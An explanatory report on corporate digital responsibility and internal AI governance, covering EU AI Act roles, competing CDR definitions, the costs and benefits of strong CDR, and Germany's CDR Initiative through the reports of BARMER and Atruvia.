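# Corporate digital responsibility programmes and AI ethics leaders inside companies

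## Background: how companies govern the AI they build and use

Internal AI governance is the set of roles, rules, reviews and records through which a company controls the artificial intelligence (AI) it builds or uses. A large firm may have a committee for contested projects, an executive who answers for them, and forms that every product team completes before a launch. A small firm may have only a page of rules about what staff can paste into a chatbot. Laws require some of these arrangements, and companies adopt many others by choice.

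Corporate digital responsibility (CDR) developed from corporate social responsibility (CSR), the view that a company is responsible for its effects on society and the environment. ISO 26000, an international guidance standard from 2010, defines social responsibility as an organisation's responsibility "for the impacts of its decisions and activities on society and the environment". The *Executive Summary* (2023) of the AI risk guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same wording. CDR applies this idea to data and digital technology, and covers the values, norms and commitments that guide a company's use of them beyond its legal duties.

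Companies usually use the term "responsible AI" for work that aims to keep AI systems safe, fair, lawful and accountable. In *Toward Effective AI Governance*, Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025) treat governance, the structures and procedures that put ethical principles into practice, as a key component of responsible AI. One common procedure is the impact assessment, a written account of whom an AI system could affect, how, and what the company will do about it. For a program that ranks job applicants, the assessor might note that people with career gaps could be ranked lower, and propose a test for that before anyone relies on the ranking.

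### Developers and deployers

A developer builds an AI system and offers it under its own name, while a deployer uses one in its own work. For example, a software firm that writes a program to rank job applicants by their CVs and sells it under its own brand is a developer. A supermarket chain that buys the program to sort applications for shelf-stacking jobs is a deployer.

EU law makes nearly the same distinction but uses "provider" instead of "developer". *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the system. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A caterer who plans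 menus with a chatbot is therefore a deployer, but a parent who asks one for a recipe is not.

One company can hold both roles, as a bank does when it builds a credit-scoring model for its own use. The supply chain can also be longer than two firms. The maker of the CV tool may have built it on a general-purpose model, a large model that can perform many different tasks, bought from a third company. The Act calls a firm in the toolmaker's position a "downstream provider". The boundaries of the roles are also unclear when work is outsourced, since a provider can be someone who "has" a system developed. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of these definitions, raises the question of how much control over the contractor is enough. A supermarket chain that commissions its own branded hiring tool might be a provider even if it wrote none of the code.

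The division matters for governance because developers and deployers make different decisions. The developer chooses the data and the model, and sets the system's "intended purpose" through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The deployer decides which vacancies to use the tool for, how far down the ranking its managers read, and whether anybody looks at the rejected applications. Under NIST's *Appendix A*, the people who handle deployment make the "contextual decisions" about how a system is used, pilot it, and check that its use complies with regulation. Each side also tends to lack information the other has. The deployer can seldom inspect the training data, and the developer may never learn what store managers do with the scores. A decision in one company can therefore undo careful governance in the other.

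### The stages of an AI product

An AI product passes through roughly six stages: idea, data, training or purchase, testing, release and monitoring. Official versions differ in the details. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, counts seven phases, from planning and design to real-world performance evaluation, and lists ethics and fairness among the considerations for the first phase.

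At the idea stage, when somebody proposes a use, an objection can change the product's purpose or end the project after only a few meetings. A colleague might ask whether the supermarket needs to rank applicants at all, or only to check that applicants for driving jobs hold a licence. Changes are still fairly easy at the data stage. If the developer plans to use past hiring records and somebody notices that managers hired few women for warehouse work, the team can look for other records or choose something else for the model to predict.

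Objections to the data used to build a model are easier to address before training, when the developer fits the model's adjustable parameters to that data. Addressing them later means doing the work again. For a company that buys an AI product to use, the equivalent point is when it signs the contract. Until then it can demand test results or go to another supplier, but afterwards it is committed to paying and has little access to the inside of the product.

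A team that finds a fault in testing two weeks before launch has a strong reason to patch it rather than redesign the system. After release, the remedies are more drastic. Under the AI Act, withdrawal keeps a system already in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall brings back or disables a system that deployers already have. Neither undoes past harm, such as an applicant missing an interview because a hiring tool wrongly ranked them last. In monitoring, the final stage, the company collects experience from actual use and decides whether the system needs correction.

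Acting on an ethical objection takes the least rework when a developer hears it at the idea or data stage, or when a deployer hears it before purchase. NIST's *Audience* (2023) similarly advises that risk management should ideally start with planning and design and continue throughout the system's life. NIST gives no cost figures for this, and the case for it is that later changes mean redoing more work. But nobody can foresee every harm at a planning meeting, and NIST warns that the data a system depends on can change over time, sometimes unexpectedly, in ways that affect how well it works. A late objection may therefore be one that nobody could have raised early. Each substantial update to a product also starts with an idea stage, so a company that missed the first chance to act early may get another.

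### From principle to outcome

Four links connect a company's stated values to the people its AI affects: principle, policy, practice and outcome. A principle is a broad statement of what the company values. A policy turns that principle into a rule for particular employees to follow. Practice is what those employees do day to day, and the outcome is what then happens to the people affected. The "govern" function in NIST's framework covers much of this, and NIST describes it as connecting the technical side of design and development to an organisation's values and principles.

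Suppose the maker of the CV-screening tool publishes the principle "our products treat all applicants fairly". This reflects a real concern. The European Commission warns on its *Employment* page on the AI Act that AI systems used in recruitment "may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination".

The principle of treating job applicants fairly becomes a policy if the firm writes down what its teams must do. For instance, the policy might require the team to compare, before every release, how often the hiring tool shortlists equally qualified men and women, and equally qualified applicants of different ethnic groups. A gap above a set size would stop the release. If nobody defines "fairly", engineers will each choose their own measure or use none. The choice matters because a tool can have equal shortlisting rates across groups but unequal error rates, or the reverse.

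The team follows the policy if it runs the comparison every time and delays the release when the tool fails, but a manager may waive the test to meet a customer's deadline. The company may also lack the data it needs. A firm with no record of applicants' ethnicity cannot compare ethnic groups, and EU law restricts the processing of such sensitive information. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the AI Omnibus, eased this restriction somewhat. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the exception that lets companies process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias used to cover only high-risk systems and now covers all AI systems and models. The amendment also makes clear that this extension does not oblige companies to look for bias.

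The last link can fail even when everyone at the software firm has followed the policy. The team may have tested the tool on applicants for office jobs, while the supermarket uses it to hire for warehouse work. Or the store managers may interview only the first five people on each list, so that a tiny difference in scores becomes a large difference in who gets an interview. The link holds only if equally qualified people from each group have about the same chance of an interview. Scholars of organisations use the term "decoupling" for gaps like these, between policy and practice or between practice and results.

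### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

Three documents come up again and again in companies' accounts of their AI governance, and they differ in legal force.

The EU AI Act is a binding regulation that sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. It entered into force in August 2024 and became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but its main requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is voluntary US guidance that divides managing AI risk into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists it as under revision. ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and processes by which an organisation runs its AI work. Companies can seek certification against it. It became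 a European standard in 2026 with its requirements unchanged, according to the British standards body BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026).

The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, delayed parts of the AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline, the rules for high-risk uses such as employment, education and access to essential services now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as safety components, from 2 August 2028. CV screening is in the first group, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems mention it by name. The Act's first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and its duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Omnibus also softened the Act's duty on staff "AI literacy". Providers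 and deployers previously had to ensure, to their best extent, that staff had a sufficient level of it, and now have to take measures to support its development.

The revision of the NIST framework is partly political. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that existing statutory definitions stay as they are. A company that models its internal rules on NIST's text may find that the text has since changed.

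Europe's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 did not make it law. The Estonian standards body EVS (2026) lists no directive or regulation as linked to the standard, and the certification company DQS, which might have an interest in claiming more, states that the standard does not by itself make a company compliant with the AI Act. A certificate is evidence of how a company organises its AI work, but it does not show whether a particular CV tool ranks people fairly.

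An authority can penalise a company for breaching a legal duty, but the company can drop a voluntary commitment whenever it wants. The same activity can be required of one organisation and voluntary for another. The European Commission's *Article 27* page sets out a duty to assess the effect of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights before deployment. Its *Recital 96* page says this duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some other deployers such as banks and insurers. Once the duty applies, a public hospital that screens CVs with the tool will have to write such an assessment, while the supermarket chain will be free to choose, at least under this article.

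Lawmakers can also change which practices are mandatory. Colorado's original AI Act would have placed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems and required annual impact assessments. The state replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes the remaining duties as transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The new law starts on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautions that a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it. The new law does not require annual impact assessments, so a firm that had prepared for them could choose whether to do them.

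DQS observes that buyers increasingly ask suppliers of AI products to show that they have documented governance. If a supermarket writes this demand into its contract with an AI developer, the developer's voluntary commitment becomes an obligation that the supermarket can enforce.

### Whether governance changes the product

The main question in this report is whether internal governance changes what companies build and release, or only what they say about it. Research has concentrated on companies' principles and policies, which are published and easy to find. Practice and outcomes are much harder to see from outside. Ribeiro and colleagues examined nine literature reviews on AI governance published between 2020 and 2024. They found that only some described concrete mechanisms inside organisations, such as audit procedures or ethics committees, and that empirical validation was lacking.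 A single author screened the results of a quick search of two digital libraries, so the study may well have missed relevant work.

In *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026), the World Benchmarking Alliance assessed 200 of the most influential digital technology companies. None provided evidence of comprehensive human rights impact assessments covering the AI they develop, buy or deploy. Many had published responsible AI principles, but far fewer offered evidence of applying them systematically. These findings concern what companies disclose, and some may do more than they publish. Investors managing more than $11 trillion have joined the Alliance's campaign on the subject and are also asking companies for evidence beyond policy statements.

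Evidence of whether a company's internal AI governance works is hard to gather. Companies rarely announce that they abandoned a harmful project at the idea stage, so the best results of governance may leave no public trace. When a product does improve, the cause may be a new law or a customer complaint rather than the ethics committee. Useful evidence includes a release that reviewers delayed, a feature that a team removed after an assessment, or a measured fall in wrongful rejections that someone can trace to the company's own rules. A new set of principles, or a new executive to oversee them, is much weaker evidence.

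## What corporate digital responsibility means

Companies and consultancies were using the term "corporate digital responsibility" before researchers had settled on a meaning for it. Carl, Blachetta and colleagues (2025), in *Gemeinsamkeiten bei Corporate Digital Responsibility schaffen*, trace it to about 2015, when the consultancy Accenture promoted it, and say that research took it up in earnest only in 2021. By then many organisations had written their own definitions. Definitions differ on whether a company counts as digitally responsible if, for instance, it does no more than obey the law, or if it buys a faulty tool from another firm.

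### Shared values and four processes

Many later papers start from the definition by Lobschat, Mueller and colleagues in *Corporate digital responsibility*, published online in November 2019 and in print in January 2021. They define CDR as "the set of shared values and norms guiding an organization's operations" in four main processes that involve digital technology and data.

The paper's example is a wearable health device, such as a wristband that tracks exercise. The cycle begins with the creation of technology and data capture, when designers choose the wristband's sensors and decide which data it will read from the wearer's phone. In the next process, operation and decision making, the company builds a profile of each wearer and recommends exercise. During inspection and impact assessment, the company checks whether the advice was sound and looks for unintended effects. The last process,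 refinement of technology and data, includes retraining the algorithms, deleting old data or retiring the product. Retiring it can be difficult because insurers may by then require the device for cover. The processes form a circle and often overlap.

Under this scheme, a company assessing its impact should ask whether its users get a fair return for their data and how its product affects people who never bought it. For example, someone who refuses to wear a tracker might pay a higher insurance premium for keeping their health data private.

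Lobschat and colleagues name four groups of stakeholders:

- organisations, which are the main bearers of the responsibility
- individual actors, who include managers, designers and other employees, and also people who do not use the technology and whom it may shut out
- institutional, governmental and legal actors, such as regulators, consumer associations and professional bodies
- artificial and technological actors, meaning algorithms, robots and AI systems that make or support decisions

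Lobschat and colleagues list algorithms as stakeholders, which is unusual. They leave open whether a company can delegate responsibility to an AI system. They argue that a company needs norms for its systems as well as its staff, and that developers should build those norms into the code.

The definition rests on the psychologist Edgar Schein's model of organisational culture, which has three layers. Shared values are the most abstract, and specific norms apply them to a particular context. The most concrete layer is artifacts and behaviours, meaning what employees make and do. For example, a company that values "respect for others" might adopt the norm that staff safeguard customers' personal data. Programmers would then add encryption even though it needs more computing power, and designers would collect only the data that a transaction requires. On this view, CDR requires employees to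 share the values and act on them, so a company cannot acquire it just by publishing a document.

Lobschat and colleagues decline to promote any particular set of values, though they suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one source. Almost any company can therefore use their definition, but it gives outsiders no fixed standard for judging a company.

### Two broader frameworks

Herden and colleagues (2021), whose definition Carl and colleagues include in their survey, start from topics rather than culture. They sort twenty topics under environment, society and governance (ESG), the headings many investors use to assess a company's conduct. The two environmental topics are digital waste and energy use, including its carbon footprint. The ten social topics include unbiased AI, surveillance, users' well-being and the fate of workers whose jobs a company automates. The eight governance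 topics mostly concern data, such as its security, storage and ownership.

This list gives managers specific subjects to look at. If a supermarket planned to replace warehouse staff with robots, the list would direct its managers to retraining those workers, whereas Lobschat and colleagues' four processes would prompt only a general question about side effects. The list also covers discarded equipment, which the culture-based definition does not mention. Herden and colleagues add a five-step guide to implementation but say much less than Lobschat and colleagues about how a value comes to affect an engineer's daily work.

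Trier, Kundisch and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Responsibility*, extend the idea beyond companies. They define digital responsibility as efforts "beyond the legal minimum" by individuals, corporations and public institutions towards a sustainable, inclusive, fair and value-based digital society. From more than 20 earlier contributions they derive eight principles: sustainability, participation, functionality, data privacy, transparency, fairness, norms and values, and accountability. CDR is the framework's corporate level, between the personal and societal levels. Fairness, for example, requires individuals to respect other people's intellectual property, companies to set prices that do not exclude whole groups, and governments to let people of every social class take part in digital life. Regulators have digital responsibilities of their own in this framework, whereas Lobschat and colleagues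 treat them as parties to whom the company answers.

The eight principles can conflict. Trier and colleagues note that transparency may work against privacy, and they acknowledge that their list is not a comprehensive moral philosophy. A company that has to choose between transparency and privacy would need another basis for deciding.

### The lack of an agreed definition

Knopf and Pick, in *Corporate Responsibility for Digital Innovation*, reviewed the English and German literature up to May 2023 and compared 18 definitions. Fourteen refer to ethical responsibility, but only eight mention anyone who is supposed to benefit, and only four refer to environmental activities. These counts cover only the wording of short definitions, and the work behind a definition can be broader. For instance, Knopf and Pick record nothing environmental in Herden and colleagues' definition, although the twenty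 topics in that paper include energy and waste. The review ends by proposing a two-sentence "unified definition", but the search for one has continued.

Two years later, Le, Sylvester and Campbell-Meier (2025), in *Unpacking Corporate Digital Responsibility*, still found the concept ambiguous, though they also saw the literature converging on recurring themes. They linked the variety of definitions to the unresolved question of whether CDR belongs inside CSR.

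Carl and colleagues tried to agree on a definition through consultation. They collected definitions from initiatives, companies and researchers, drafted their own, revised it using written comments from six experts, then held a workshop with 15 experts from research, business, civil society and public bodies. Participants objected to "value chain" because it suggested manufacturing, and to "requirements" because it sounded passive. The final definition, translated from German, is that CDR stands for companies' holistic, responsible conduct with regard to the effects of digital technologies and data.

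The new definition does not require CDR to go beyond the law. Early German definitions emphasised that condition, but Carl and colleagues point out that regulation has changed fundamentally since 2015, with the EU's AI Act and its laws on digital services and markets. Their definition should stay usable as the law changes. However, it leaves "responsible" undefined, so two companies could both accept it and still disagree about nearly every decision. Carl and colleagues intend it as a common starting point, with the older definitions still available for detail.

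### CDR, CSR, compliance and AI governance

Lobschat and colleagues want companies to treat CDR separately from CSR because digital technology develops exponentially, is so pervasive that people can hardly avoid it, and is malleable, meaning that its uses and effects change after release. Malleability is probably the best argument. Social media algorithms built to maximise engagement contributed to the spread of false news, although nobody designed social media for that purpose. A company cannot foresee all such effects when it approves a product, so it needs norms that apply throughout the product's use. *Corporate Responsibility in the Digital Era* (2023) quotes Mihale-Wilson and colleagues, who make the related argument that managing these consequences requires a strong focus on technology.

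On the other side, Herden and colleagues regard CDR as an extension of CSR, and the management researcher Michael Wade calls it a subset. They argue that the underlying obligations are the same: a company should not discriminate, deceive its customers or waste energy, with or without software. In 1985, the philosopher Deborah Johnson similarly described the problems of computer ethics as new versions of old ones. Separating CDR from CSR could also give employees conflicting instructions if the two departments each write rules about discrimination.

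Some writers take a middle position. SERVSIG's *From Principles to Practice* (2024) treats CDR as one part of an overall CSR model, implemented in basically the same way. Van der Merwe and Al Achkar, whose work that article draws on, agree but still want CDR clearly distinguished from CSR because it focuses on technology. Lankoski and Smith, in *Corporate Responsibility Meets the Digital Economy*, keep the general questions of corporate responsibility (for what, toward whom, and by whom) and ask how digitalisation changes the answers.

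The case for separating digital responsibility from CSR shows that companies need specialists and continuous monitoring for digital products, but not that they need different values. A drinks company needs hydrologists to judge its effect on groundwater, but their work can still belong to CSR. Much of the dispute is therefore about organisation, such as which department has the budget and expertise. That choice can affect results if a CSR team lacks the knowledge to question an engineer, or a digital team has no interest in carbon emissions.

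Most definitions of CDR cover only what a company does beyond its legal duties, so what counts as CDR changes when the law does. For example, Colorado dropped its planned requirement for annual impact assessments, so a firm there that does them anyway can count them as CDR instead of compliance.

Internal AI governance overlaps with both CDR and compliance. CDR supplies values that governance rules and reviews apply, but it also covers technology that doesn't use AI. For example, how long a supermarket keeps the purchase records from its loyalty cards is a matter for CDR even if no algorithm ever processes them. The technical file that the AI Act will require for a high-risk hiring tool is part of AI governance and compliance, and preparing it is not voluntary.

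### Three hard cases

A clothing retailer might comply fully with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), answering customers' requests for their data and deleting records on time, but never ask whether customers would object to any of its lawful practices. Under Trier and colleagues' definition, this retailer would show no digital responsibility, because it does only the legal minimum. Herden and colleagues, who use a pyramid of economic, legal, ethical and philanthropic responsibilities, would find that it meets its legal responsibilities but neglects its ethical ones. Lobschat and colleagues treat the GDPR as an important source for a company's norms, but they also expect specific engagement beyond it. Carl and colleagues' definition does not settle whether legal compliance alone counts as digital responsibility.

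Under the "beyond the law" test, the same conduct can pass in one place and fail in another. If a second retailer did the same in a US state with no general privacy law, its customers would have the same protection, but it would pass the test because it acted voluntarily. The test measures a company's initiative and is a poor guide to how well the company treats people.

A supermarket chain might buy a CV-screening tool that ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Lobschat and colleagues say that companies acquiring technology should consider ethics when choosing software and carry out due diligence, and that a system's creators cannot bear all the responsibility for it. A chain that never asked the vendor about bias therefore failed when it bought the tool. If it did ask and the vendor misled it, the chain still has to inspect the results and stop using the tool once the bias appears.

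Both frameworks cover the harm, since Herden and colleagues include unbiased AI among their topics and Trier and colleagues include fairness among their principles. They cover the buyer's part in it less fully. Some narrower definitions do not cover the case at all. The code of Germany's CDR Initiative, a group of companies that a federal ministry convened in 2018, emphasises consumers, and Wirtz and colleagues define CDR for service firms in terms of their dealings with customers, but a rejected job applicant may be neither. The chain may also have broken anti-discrimination law, which would make this a compliance failure as well.

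The last company runs an AI system that treats everyone fairly but uses a lot of electricity. Herden and colleagues explicitly include energy use in CDR. Under Trier and colleagues' sustainability principle, companies should weigh a digital service's power consumption against the value it adds. They cite an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, produced 552 tons of carbon dioxide, equivalent to more than 500 economy-class flights from Frankfurt to New York. Lobschat and colleagues don't mention the environment in their definition, but they do in their account of impact assessment, where they use Bitcoin's electricity consumption as the example. They expect CDR and CSR to overlap on such questions.

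All three frameworks give the company a reason to examine its energy use, though none sets a limit. The same consumption might be acceptable for a system that detects tumours but wasteful for one that writes advertisements. The company also risks leaving nobody in charge of AI's energy use if the AI team checks only for fairness and the sustainability team counts only buildings and vehicles.

### Why a company may choose weak CDR

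Strong CDR costs money, and a company that profits from data may lose more by it than it gains. Wirtz and colleagues call this trade-off the "CDR calculus" in *Corporate Digital Responsibility in Service Firms and Their Ecosystems* (2022). On the benefit side are a lower risk of fines, lawsuits and scandal, and greater trust in the brand. The costs include running the programme, with its staff, training and oversight. They also include opportunity costs, which are the income, convenience for customers and savings that the company gives up by using data less freely. In simplified form:

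net value of strong CDR = avoided losses + value of trust − forgone gains − running costs

Suppose a grocery chain earns €5 million a year by selling insights from its loyalty-card data. A strong CDR programme would end those sales and cost another €1 million a year. It would also remove a 5% annual chance of a scandal costing €40 million, which is worth an average of €2 million a year, and build customer trust worth €1 million a year. The total cost would be €6 million a year for benefits of €3 million, so a manager who looked only at profit would reject the programme. If tougher enforcement raised the annual chance of the €40 million loss to 12.5%, the benefits would rise to €6 million and the chain would break even.

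This calculation includes harm to customers only if it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or lost sales for the company, and often it does not. Wirtz and colleagues note that customers may have no realistic alternative to a digital service and can seldom track where their data goes. They cite an analysis of eBay's privacy policy which found that users agreed to share data with 909 partners, whose policies totalled some 2 million words. Hardly any customer could read all of these policies, let alone leave because of something in them.

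Companies have reasons for poor practice besides selling data. *The Importance of Corporate Digital Responsibility in a Digital Service World* (Kunz, Wirtz and colleagues, 2024) includes better customer experience and higher productivity among them. Customers also receive some of these benefits. A personalised service may be quicker and more convenient because the company knows so much about the customer, which makes it easier for managers to regard weak CDR as good service.

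Wirtz and colleagues expect companies to practise good CDR when its benefits outweigh its costs, or when the costs are only slightly greater and managers will give up some profit to avoid doing harm. Where the lost profit would be too large, they think regulation is necessary. Lobschat and colleagues also doubt that financial returns alone can justify CDR, since the costs come early and the returns are slow and hard to calculate. They expect that a chief executive with ethical commitments will sometimes sacrifice profit.

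Wade and Wirtz made a business case for CDR in a *Harvard Business Review* article of July 2026. According to a summary by the records-management association RIMPA, *Corporate Digital Responsibility* (2026), they argue that trust is becoming one of companies' greatest competitive advantages as AI spreads, and they cite legal action over data collection, biased recruitment and facial recognition. This is compatible with the calculus. If customers care more about trust and regulators act more often, both terms on the benefit side grow, and strong CDR becomes worthwhile for more companies.

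Trier and colleagues report, however, that customers value CDR compliance as they perceive it. Their perception can differ from what a company does, and a company can exploit that difference through ethics washing. This means presenting ethical commitments to improve its reputation without letting them constrain its decisions. In the invented example, a grocery chain that published a code but kept selling its data might gain much of the €1 million in trust and keep the €5 million in sales until someone found out.

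## What corporate digital responsibility programmes contain

A CDR programme usually combines a code, a person in charge, targets, training, supplier rules and a public report. Some companies also seek a label for a product. How firmly each of these elements binds a company depends on who checks it and what happens after a breach. Germany's CDR Initiative, which the federal government supports, uses all the elements except the label. Its members publish reports, so outsiders can compare a company's commitments with what it did.

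### Germany's CDR Initiative

The Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection (BMJV) and a group of companies started the initiative in May 2018. That October, the ministry named Deutsche Telekom, Miele, the Otto Group, SAP, Telefónica Deutschland and the newspaper *Die Zeit* as participants in talks about the initiative's principles (BMJV, 2018). The code followed in June 2021. According to the science news service idw, a University of Bayreuth spin-off called concern worked on the code for the ministry.

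The initiative moved to the environment ministry in 2022, along with responsibility for consumer protection, and has since returned to the justice ministry. Concern and ConPolicy, a consumer-policy institute, have run its office since January 2023, according to the profile *Corporate Digital Responsibility Initiative*. A firm that helped write the code therefore now helps run the office that recruits members and publishes their reports. The office encourages and supports companies and has no regulatory role.

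Members differ widely in size and business. Four companies joined in May 2024 (CDR Initiative, 2024): Atruvia, which supplies IT to Germany's cooperative banks; bitkasten, which digitises post; the construction company Markgraf; and New Work, which owns the career network XING. The online fashion retailer Zalando left the same month. In *After successful collaboration* (CDR Initiative, 2024), the initiative's office thanked Zalando and regretted its departure but gave no reason. Zalando's exit shows that a member can give up the code without a penalty. The company remained interested in the subject, and its general counsel spoke at the initiative's conference in October 2025.

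Between February and April 2026, the CDR Initiative announced the schoolbook publisher Cornelsen as a development partner, closer work with the email provider Tuta, and a consumer-protection foundation as a thematic partner. Members sign the code, but companies can become development partners without joining, according to the CDR Initiative's *Thematic partnership* (2025). The initiative can therefore reach more companies without increasing the number that have to report.

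### The code and its targets

CDR Initiative's *Our objectives* sets out the code's nine principles. Members promise to do no harm to consumers, not to discriminate against them unfairly, and to use technical systems only where the benefits to consumers "far outweigh the risks". These promises are demanding, since even a bank whose fraud filter wrongly blocks a customer's card on holiday has arguably harmed a consumer. The principles don't define harm or give companies a way to weigh a small benefit to many people against a serious loss to a few.

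Five fields of action sit below the principles: data handling, education, climate and resource protection, employee involvement, and inclusion. They contain fifteen goals, seven of them on data. The data goals include countering bias, profiling customers fairly, and taking responsibility for data beyond the company.

For most of the data goals, CDR Initiative's *Data handling* suggests "potential measures". To counter bias, a company could analyse its algorithms, document the results internally and judge whether they are acceptable. It could also regularly review complex models that significantly affect customers. A company that did both would have the beginnings of internal audit, in which employees who did not build an AI system examine it against stated criteria.

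Members can choose much easier measures. BARMER, a large statutory health insurer, met the bias goal with workshops for managers and AI project staff and a discussion group across departments. The measure in BARMER's *CDR-Kodex Maßnahmenbericht* (2023) repeats almost word for word the first suggestion on the initiative's list, to make employees aware of the ethical risks of bias. Workshops may help staff notice a problem, but they don't establish whether a particular model treats people differently.

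The data goals contain no figures or deadlines, so almost any effort can satisfy them. One reasonable argument for this flexibility is that a health insurer and a builder face different digital risks, and a compulsory list might have both doing work that helps nobody. Boin (2022), in a thesis on the initiative's viability, starts from a related argument, Michael Porter and Mark Kramer's criticism of mandatory CSR programmes. However, outsiders cannot rank members by how well they meet a goal or tell when a member has failed to meet it.

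### People, training and suppliers

The code's eighth principle requires members to assign ultimate responsibility for their technical systems to "a clearly designated human officer". It does not specify whether this officer can stop a project. BARMER assigns CDR to a board member, Siegmar Nesch, and gives strategic responsibility to its chief digital officer, Marek Rydzewski. A coordinator supports the work, and about 600 "DigiCoaches" spread digital skills and enthusiasm through the company's units. This arrangement gives employees someone to take concerns to, but the coaches' task is to promote digital technology responsibly rather than to check it.

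Atruvia's arrangement was less settled when it reported in November 2025. According to its *CDR-Kodex Maßnahmenbericht* (2025), the company set up a central sustainability hub in the second quarter of that year to coordinate its specialist teams, and it plans to add CDR to the hub's work.

Training is common because a company can introduce it quickly and count who attended. Atruvia's staff must take regular courses on data protection, information security and risk management. Employees who breach the security rules face a disciplinary process, and an independent body audits the company's compliance with those rules. Atruvia is also certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. For bias in AI, it describes training sessions and talks but no disciplinary process or independent audit. Its enforcement is strictest in information security, where a certifiable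 standard and EU financial law already set detailed requirements.

Supplier rules can be more binding than the code because a company can enforce them through its contracts. The initiative suggests that companies using another firm's data or models should get the information they need to use them ethically. Before signing a contract for a CV-screening tool, for example, a supermarket chain following this advice would ask how the developer had tested it on men and women.

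At Atruvia, a central office must take part in purchases that affect information security. The company keeps a register of service providers, includes security requirements in every contract, and audits the services that outside firms deliver. Its stated requirements for suppliers cover security, software ownership and the separation of Atruvia's systems from those of other customers, but not whether a supplier's model is fair.

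### The public report

Members of the CDR Initiative must report at least one measure for every goal and justify any omission. The reports focus on measures that go beyond the law or apply it in ways especially helpful to consumers. The initiative's *CDR Code and Reports* makes each company solely responsible for the content of its report and provides for no outside check or penalty. General law on misleading advertising could still apply to a false claim.

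The reporting duty has also weakened. Members published their first reports in July 2022, and a year later the CDR Initiative (2023) stated that members report annually. Under the current rule, each member must publish at least one report and then update it as required. Atruvia published its first report eighteen months after joining. If a company never reports again, readers cannot learn whether it continued its measures or whether they worked.

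The reports contain useful information. German law requires health insurers to give patients a statement of costs on request. BARMER's customers found these statements hard to understand, so the company added a cost overview with charts and filters to its app. This is a good example of corporate digital responsibility because BARMER made legally required information more useful. BARMER also admits that its strict login procedure for health data puts some people off using its digital services, which a company that wanted only to advertise would probably have left out.

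In a representative online survey published by the CDR Initiative in October 2025, consumers wanted companies to use independent audits and train their staff in CDR. The code suggests training, but members' reports do not need an independent audit. According to the CDR Initiative's *Retrospective on the sixth CDR conference* (2025), 34% of respondents had avoided a digital product or service because they disliked how the company behaved. If those answers are accurate, companies can lose customers through bad conduct. But people can react only to conduct they hear about, and a company is unlikely to disclose its worst failures in a report it writes itself.

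A formal standard could give auditors criteria to test against. The German standards body DIN first discussed a possible CDR standard in October 2024 and did so again in February 2025. The agenda in DIN's *Normung von Corporate Digital Responsibility* included how companies might organise CDR internally and report on it.

### From commitment to measure at Atruvia

Atruvia provides software to all of Germany's Volksbanken and Raiffeisenbanken, the country's two main groups of cooperative banks, so a fault in one of its models could affect customers nationwide. By signing the code, it committed to actively countering bias in data analysis. It says it trains its own AI models on balanced data from banks in different regions, of different sizes and with different kinds of customers, and checks the models for bias with what it calls static tests. The report marks this measure as implemented.

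This is more specific than BARMER's workshops because it describes a choice developers make when they build a model. Training a model on records from a balanced mix of banks could prevent it from working well for big cities and badly for villages, but would not remove a bias that all the banks share. If most of them had lent less to women than to men in the same financial position, the model could learn to do the same.

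Atruvia does not say which models it tested, which groups of people it compared or how large a gap between them it would accept, and it publishes no results. Readers therefore learn the company's policy and its assurance that staff follow it, but not whether customers are treated more fairly.

Atruvia's work on accessibility is much closer to a checkable commitment. The company uses international guidelines with 86 criteria for making websites usable by people with disabilities. An outside body audits its products, and it is developing a technical framework that its teams must follow unless they have good reasons not to. It also wants to voluntarily extend many of the legal requirements for consumer products to the software that bank employees use. A comparable commitment on bias would state which groups the company compares and what difference between them is too large, and would have an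 outsider test for it.

Only a small part of the report concerns AI. Two of its twenty measures are mainly about it, and two more mention it:

- The bias measure covers training data and tests.
- Another measure describes plainGPT, a protected version of ChatGPT that passes no personal data or queries to OpenAI. Atruvia lists it under fair profiling, although its purpose is confidentiality.
- A measure on education mentions a programme that trains employees as AI and data experts.
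- A measure on cybersecurity presents AI as a success in detecting fraud.

AI fraud detection probably deserves more attention than it gets. A false alarm can stop an honest customer's payment, and the customer may not know why. Atruvia describes the benefits of its fraud detection but does not give an error rate or explain how a customer can challenge a mistake. The other sixteen measures include a solar installation that employees helped to finance, a calculator for customers' carbon footprints, and the donation of old laptops. All of these fit the code, which covers much more than AI. Atruvia devotes only a few paragraphs to how it governs its AI.

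The labels for progress are also unreliable. Atruvia marks nineteen measures as implemented and one as planned. One of the nineteen is supposed to educate people about the ethics of digital technology, but Atruvia says only that it aspires to discuss the subject with customers and experts, and names no event. Another is environmentally friendly purchasing, although Atruvia has not yet finished its plan to display sustainable products prominently in the purchasing system. The one "planned" measure is work on accessibility, much of which was already under way.

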